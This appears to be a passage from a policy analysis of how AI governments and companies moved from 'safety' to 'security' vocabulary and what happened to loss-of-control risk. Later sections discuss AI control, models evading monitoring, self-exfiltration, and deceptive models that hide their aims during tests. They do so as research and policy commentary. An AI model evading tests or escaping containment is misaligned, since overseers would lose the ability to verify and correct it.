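Companies had the most reason to adopt official language when they wanted something from officials. OpenAI used some of that language before the renamings. In July 2024, Altman published an opinion piece in The Washington Post about making "democratic AI" prevail over "authoritarian AI". According to *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024), he called control of AI the "urgent question of our time". He was referring to which countries would control the technology, which is a separate question from whether anyone could control it. A reader who searched only for the word "control" would confuse the two.

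The UK government's February 2025 press release on the renaming quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as promising to keep working with the institute "to ensure secure deployment". An AI developer might more naturally have written "safe deployment". But this is a single phrase in a government announcement about a new security institute, and it may only reflect politeness towards the government.

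In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asked for a more careful tone in discussions of AI's risks, but did not ask people to stop discussing them. He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people had become prominent by using "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He thought this had made a backlash inevitable.

By June 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, was asking Washington for rules that explicitly covered loss of control. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that AI was advancing much faster than legislation. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted Trump's executive order to go further and require tests for risks from cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The order's own benchmark covers only cyber-attacks.

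OpenAI's proposals to the government that month were closer to the administration's vocabulary. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, lists among the blueprint's main elements a national "resilience strategy" covering computing, biodefence and cybersecurity, and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI's own framework treats self-improvement as a possible threat to human control. The proposal would thus have given the center part of the loss-of-control problem, which Lutnick's task list omitted, without using that term. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, written for the general public that month, said more simply that powerful systems must remain "subject to human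 control".

In these examples, a document's particular reader and subject explain its wording better than whether it was a technical document or one written for a government. OpenAI used the language of national rivalry and resilience with American officials, but it gave "loss of control" its own heading in a document for Californian and European regulators. It used "security" most heavily in a technical post about its own laboratories.

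### The statements of autumn 2026

By the autumn, company leaders were writing publicly and at length about control. The September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) put losing control of AI systems first in a list of serious risks, ahead of misuse and economic disruption. It called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined what it calls "AI safety legislation". The introduction uses "safety" three times and never uses "security". Amodei wrote that "whether we lose control of a model" depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. One of the essay's five proposed principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

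Amodei still surrounds these warnings with optimism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found it frustrating that Amodei again opened with AI's great potential and asserted, without really arguing, that things would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. The complaint is fair, but it is about Amodei's argument, not about hiding the risk behind a milder word.

Google also kept the older vocabulary. In October it published an account of its new model titled "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely".

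On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

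They also argued that alignment might not be enough, because even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This worry is broader than the one in OpenAI's frameworks, which are mostly about models that evade or disobey people. A system could do what its makers intended and still leave them unable to follow or check its decisions. OpenAI proposed that the limits could loosen as people became more confident in safety, security and alignment methods, again listing "security" alongside other terms.

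The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes a 2023 statement that Altman and Brockman wrote with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They warned of systems with "power beyond any technology yet created" and wanted the public to decide democratically what limits those systems should have. The 2026 proposal adds a limit on capability itself, but the concern about control is the same. Although OpenAI had signed the White House's Joint Commitment in September, its leaders still used "superintelligence" in the older sense.

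## What the new vocabulary keeps and drops, and whether the words matter

AI companies mostly chose their wording to suit the reader and the subject. Governments changed their vocabulary more deliberately, and their documents show which risks they dropped along with the old words. The table compares the founding remits of the British and American institutes with four later texts: the ministers' documents on the UK renaming, Howard Lutnick's statement on the US centre, Executive Order 14409, and the Joint Commitment that six companies signed at the White House. "Named" means the text describes the risk in some form. "Implied" means a general phrase in the text's tasks or promises could cover the risk, and "excluded" means officials ruled the subject out.

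| Risk | UK remit, 2023 | US remit, 2023 | UK renaming, 2025 | US statement, 2025 | Order 14409, 2026 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Implied | Named | Named | Absent | Implied |
| Cyber-attack | Named | Implied | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Fraud and other crime | Implied | Implied | Named | Absent | Named | Absent |
| Foreign models | Absent | Absent | Implied | Named | Absent | Absent |
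| Loss of control | Named | Implied | Named | Implied | Absent | Implied |
| Bias | Named | Named | Excluded | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Misinformation | Named | Implied | Excluded | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| Effects on work and society | Named | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. British ministers ruled out "freedom of speech" as a subject but did not name misinformation, and Lutnick's phrase "malign foreign influence" covers propaganda only when a foreign power is behind it. The order's text in the Federal Register does mention adversaries, but as thieves of American technology rather than makers of dangerous models.

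Officials tended to keep the risks that have a culprit. Cyber-attack is the only risk that every text covers, while no text after 2023 covers bias or the effects on work and society. Loss of control has no obvious culprit, but it can be as deadly as a weapon, and only the order leaves it out altogether.

The American texts never named loss of control, so Lutnick had no mention of it to drop in 2025 and only replaced "dangerous capabilities" with the narrower "demonstrable risks". Peter Kyle did name it, though not in the press release. The order bases its test on hacking skill, which is easier to measure than a tendency to disobey. Loss of control returned as a subject in September 2026 with the Joint Commitment. According to Duball, the companies also promised in it to monitor the "alignment" of their models. That covers a model that disobeys, but not people losing the ability to correct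 or stop it, so the table lists loss of control as "implied". The incidents with OpenAI's agents, rather than new vocabulary, seem to have brought the subject back, since Trump's only change of vocabulary that day was to "super intelligence".

### Is "security" clearer, more popular and better funded?

"Security" covers less than "safety" did. An agency with a remit as wide as Kamala Harris's definition of AI safety can justify almost any choice of work. If a minister promises to deal with weapons, hacking and fraud, it is easier to tell whether the staff are doing so.

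"AI security" is not obviously the clearer term. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for the whole field, drawn up with the help of more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. It says the meaning of "AI security" has shifted dramatically over the past decade. The term began as a name for the study of tampered inputs and training data that mislead simple classifiers, and now also covers the theft of models, AI-assisted hacking and defence, and the containment of AI agents that may be malicious. The experts ranked a standard set of terms for the field among their ten most cost-effective proposals, so they were probably unhappy with the existing ones.

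Gekker and colleagues also define "AI security" differently from the governments. They mean the overlap between AI and cybersecurity, and they say that AI's wider role in national security strategy is not their main subject. Testing whether a chatbot helps with nerve gas counts as "AI security" for a British minister, but it does not obviously fit their definition. Their definition does include containing a disobedient AI agent, which the British press release did not mention.

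Supporters of the change also expect "security" to win votes from both parties. The best evidence is the House Science Committee's unanimous vote for the bill that would put "Security" in the US centre's name. But the bill also gave the centre no power to regulate, which could explain the vote just as well. To isolate the effect of the word, researchers would have to show the same bill under two names to similar groups of voters or legislators.

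The word "safety" may also have been less of a political liability than it seemed in early 2025. Duball reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, standing with Trump in September 2026, told reporters there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". The administration probably disliked regulation and content policing more than the word itself. People could use the word at the White House again once it meant voluntary promises by companies.

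The argument about money and secrets is strongest for security in the narrow sense. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified intelligence about threats with AI companies, help vet staff who handle sensitive systems, and pay for protections that no company could justify commercially. A hostile intelligence service may be willing to spend far more on stealing a model than a company can spend on guarding it, so there is a reasonable case for public money. However, three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that the recommendations could enlarge its market. Independent reviewers at RAND, the research institute where several other authors work, had seen that disclosure when they checked the paper.

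Evidence that the name brings in funding is harder to find. The British institute is well funded, but it was already handling secret material when it was still called a "safety" institute. Japan planned to expand its institute without changing the name, and the US centre still had a small budget more than a year after it received its national-security tasks.

### Harms without an enemy

The main objection to a security framing is that people looking for an adversary will miss harm that no adversary caused. The table gives this some support, and research on safeguards provides an example. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) describes papers showing that hate-speech classifiers, methods for removing toxic language and alignment training can harm racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Suppose a filter flags harmless messages in that dialect as abuse. A security tester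 would check whether an attacker could get past the filter, and might even see a stricter filter as an improvement. The tester would have little reason to check whose messages it wrongly blocks.

However, these subjects also got little attention under the name "AI safety". Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences held between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 papers classed as AI safety, only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, and eight papers mentioned race. This is partly because Silva classed most work on social bias as "ethics" and kept "safety" for misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. But AI companies define safety in roughly the same way in their own risk frameworks, and Silva points out that most of these frameworks contain nothing that would trigger action over discrimination.

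Silva mentions two exceptions, Nvidia and Cohere. Cohere's "Secure AI Frontier Model Framework" covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. So a company can use "secure" in its title and still address accidents, while others write about "safety" and leave out discrimination. The critics' worry about bias therefore applies more to the remits that ministers wrote than to the word they chose.

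Another objection is that security work tends towards secrecy, though this is truer of intelligence agencies than of security engineers. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing incident reports and threat intelligence second in importance of all their proposals, and thought an open library of tools and guidance would be the most cost-effective step. But they mostly had in mind sharing among companies and governments, not with the public.

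Secrecy does more harm with some risks than with others. There are good reasons not to publish a working cyber-attack or instructions for a weapon. But if testers discover that models are getting better at evading monitoring, developers everywhere need to know, including those in countries the testers do not trust. A government that treats both kinds of finding as "security" matters may well keep both secret.

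The same problem appears between states. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". It quotes Amazon telling the US government that "technological dynamism and open markets" served national security best. Officials can therefore cite "security" to support testing a powerful model before release, because of what it might do, or to oppose testing as a delay that could let China build one first. Safety advocates who adopt the word to win over hawks risk strengthening the case against testing as much as the case for it.

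The new names have not stopped allies from working together. British and American testers published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 after both renamings, though the subject was a Chinese model. Cooperation with rivals is harder, and documents about it can use both "safety" and "security". Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in November, calls the risks of frontier models "inherently global" and states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. That position is at least awkward for any government that treats AI mainly as a race.

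### AI and the theory of securitisation

Political scientists call the process of turning an issue into a matter of security "securitisation". In this theory, which the Copenhagen School of international relations developed, leaders make an issue a matter of security by presenting it as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. Security is therefore not an objective condition. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) explains that the public, legislators or another audience that matters must also accept the threat and tolerate the response.

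By this standard the British renaming is a weak case. In Munich, Kyle spoke of catastrophe, but he asked for no extraordinary powers, and the institute still cannot compel companies to do anything. The American measures of June 2026 fit better because they included a classified test and export controls on two Anthropic models. The Congressional Research Service says the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. These measures did not depend on the name of the US centre, which then contained neither "safety" nor "security".

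The securitisation of AI began before the word "security" was adopted. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, count warnings of existential risk from AI as securitising moves. On that view, campaigners who talked about human extinction under the heading of "AI safety" were already asking for emergency treatment. Governments accepted the urgency in 2025 and 2026 but applied it mostly to other dangers.

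Guo and Zhang wanted to know why governments that use the same words make such different rules. They took official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025 and looked at which words appear near "safety", within a stretch of 15 words or fixed phrases. To measure how closely two words *x* and *y* belong together, they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

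NPMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of stretches of text that contain *x*, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 if the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always appear together.

| Texts | Closest words to "safety" (score) |
|---|---|
| European Union | Health (0.52), security (0.32) |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) |
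| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word but regulate different things. In their account, Europe regulates a product that needs a certificate, the United States a system to improve, and China part of the social order. If Guo and Zhang are right, replacing the word would do little to bring the three closer.

The study has some weaknesses as a guide to the renamings. The Chinese row covers the broader word *anquan*, so it is not directly comparable. The American texts include President Biden's 2023 order, which has been revoked, and their most central terms include privacy, employment and education, which are very different from Lutnick's list of tasks. The American row therefore probably describes the vocabulary that officials were about to abandon.

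*High vs. Low AGI* predicts that if development moves behind a security perimeter, warnings about abstract threats will become more persuasive, because people will lose the everyday experience of AI that they could set against official claims. This is a plausible reason to worry about the classified tests and the halt to the US centre's reports. But in 2026 concern rose because of concrete incidents that companies and testers disclosed, such as the breach of Hugging Face, so openness can also make a threat more convincing.

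### The model as the adversary

Security thinking can address loss of control by treating the misbehaving model as the adversary, which gives defenders of the new vocabulary a good reply to the charge that it ignores the problem. The British institute's control team works this way, and OpenAI took the same approach in its August 2026 post on pacing. Gekker and colleagues allow for it in their definition of AI security, and one of them, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, works on controlling misaligned AI.

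Several of the experts' proposals follow from this idea. The experts ranked rules on what an AI agent may access, with auditable records, third in importance. They also wanted developers to plan for an AI system attacking the computers it runs on, and to look for mathematical proof that certain dangerous actions, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer, are impossible. These proposals apply the security engineer's habit of planning for the worst case, which suits a model that may be looking for gaps. They also don't depend on settling whether the model "really" means harm, a question that took up much of the argument over Mythos 5.

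But containment limits what a bad model can do without making it good. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) distinguishes between arguments based on control, which hold as long as the protective measures do, and arguments based on the model's own properties, which depend on knowing what is inside it. If models become much more capable than their guards, arguments based on control weaken, and someone will need to have worked on alignment by then.

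The reply also leaves out failures in which nobody breaks a rule. For example, a finance ministry might let an AI system draft its budgets. The system stays within its permissions and does what officials ask, and they approve its drafts. After ten years, nobody in the ministry can check the system's reasoning or do the work without it. A security team would find no violations in the logs. The system never acted against anyone's intentions, but the officials could no longer correct it, so whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman described a similar problem when they warned that even an aligned system might be beyond human control.

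The new vocabulary also leaves out ordinary incompetence. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits" could cause real harm, according to Duball. "Security" has always covered exploits, and it also covers misalignment if the model is treated as an adversary. But it doesn't naturally cover errors, unless a security institute also does a safety engineer's job.

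### Whether names lead or follow the work

Silva's count of papers shows a large shift towards security among researchers, but the timing does not fit the explanation that they were following governments. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of AI safety papers on understanding how models work fell from 56% to 33%, while the combined share on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. Silva attributes this to the spread of large language models, since attacks on chatbots and safeguards for them grew as companies released more chatbots. Safety research's share of all accepted papers rose most between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4%, before either renaming. Many of the papers accepted in 2025 must also have been finished or nearly finished when Kyle spoke in Munich.

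The 60% is not all security research either. The table shows what the three groups contained over the whole period.

| Group | Main contents | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, defence and systemic control | Attacks on models to find weaknesses (422), resistance to hostile inputs (127) | 549 |
| Capability control and unlearning | Alignment training (398) | 398 |
| Threat modelling, elicitation and evaluations | Safeguards (124), tests for harmful output (91), smaller subjects (44) | 259 |

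Every paper under "capability control" is about alignment training, which is a safety subject by most definitions. These papers make up a third of the three groups combined. The 2020 figures are also shaky because they rest on 34 papers, so 18% is about six papers. The language models that sorted the papers agreed only moderately on which ones had safety as a main goal, though human checkers mostly confirmed the labels that Silva used.

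Few of the papers deal directly with the risks that governments talk about most. In six years, 28 papers, or 1.3%, covered control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Silva left out preprints, workshop papers and company reports, where much of this work appears, so the true share is probably higher. Still, the low share suggests that governments that want this research may have to fund it or do it themselves, whatever they call their institutes.

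Seth and Sankarapu read the renamings differently, as part of a retreat from checking whether AI is safe. They argue that laws increasingly require proof that a model has no hidden aims, which behavioural tests cannot provide. A model that hides its aims whenever it is tested leaves the same record as a model that has none to hide. Their argument is strongest for a model that always recognises a test. If a deceptive model instead had a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing its aims in each test, it would still have about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests. A clean record would then be some evidence that a model has no hidden aims, though weak.

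In their view, better evidence would come from inside the model, through interpretability research. They see a retreat there too, with Google DeepMind turning to more modest methods, and they group this with the two renamings and the summits' move from "safety" to "impact". They grant that each renaming had its own cause, that outside testing of behaviour grew over the same period, and that they are describing a direction rather than a measured trend.

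The figures for published research only partly support their reading. Interpretability's share of safety papers fell, but the number of such papers rose from about 19 in 2020 to more than 400 in 2025. Their account of the institutions is more accurate for Washington than for London, where the institute opened an alignment team after "safety" was dropped from its name. The British press release fits the word "retreat" if it means that ministers stopped presenting catastrophic risk as the public reason for testing, but the word does not describe what the institute's staff did next.

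The US centre has been renamed twice, which provides something close to a natural experiment. The first new name came with a list of tasks, and the centre's published work followed that list closely. The second seems to have come without one, and there is little sign that the work changed. The sample is small and the second renaming is only weeks old, but the evidence suggests that staff are guided more by their instructions than by the centre's name, and that a new name matters mainly when someone uses the change to rewrite those instructions.

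Words have a more direct effect when a rule depends on them, as Order 14409 depends on the phrase "covered frontier model". Even then, the right wording also needs a way to enforce it. Seth and Sankarapu cite California, where a 2024 bill would have required an outside assessment of a model's safety and a means of shutting the model down. The governor vetoed it, and the law that replaced it in 2025 kept the language about catastrophic risk but dropped both requirements.
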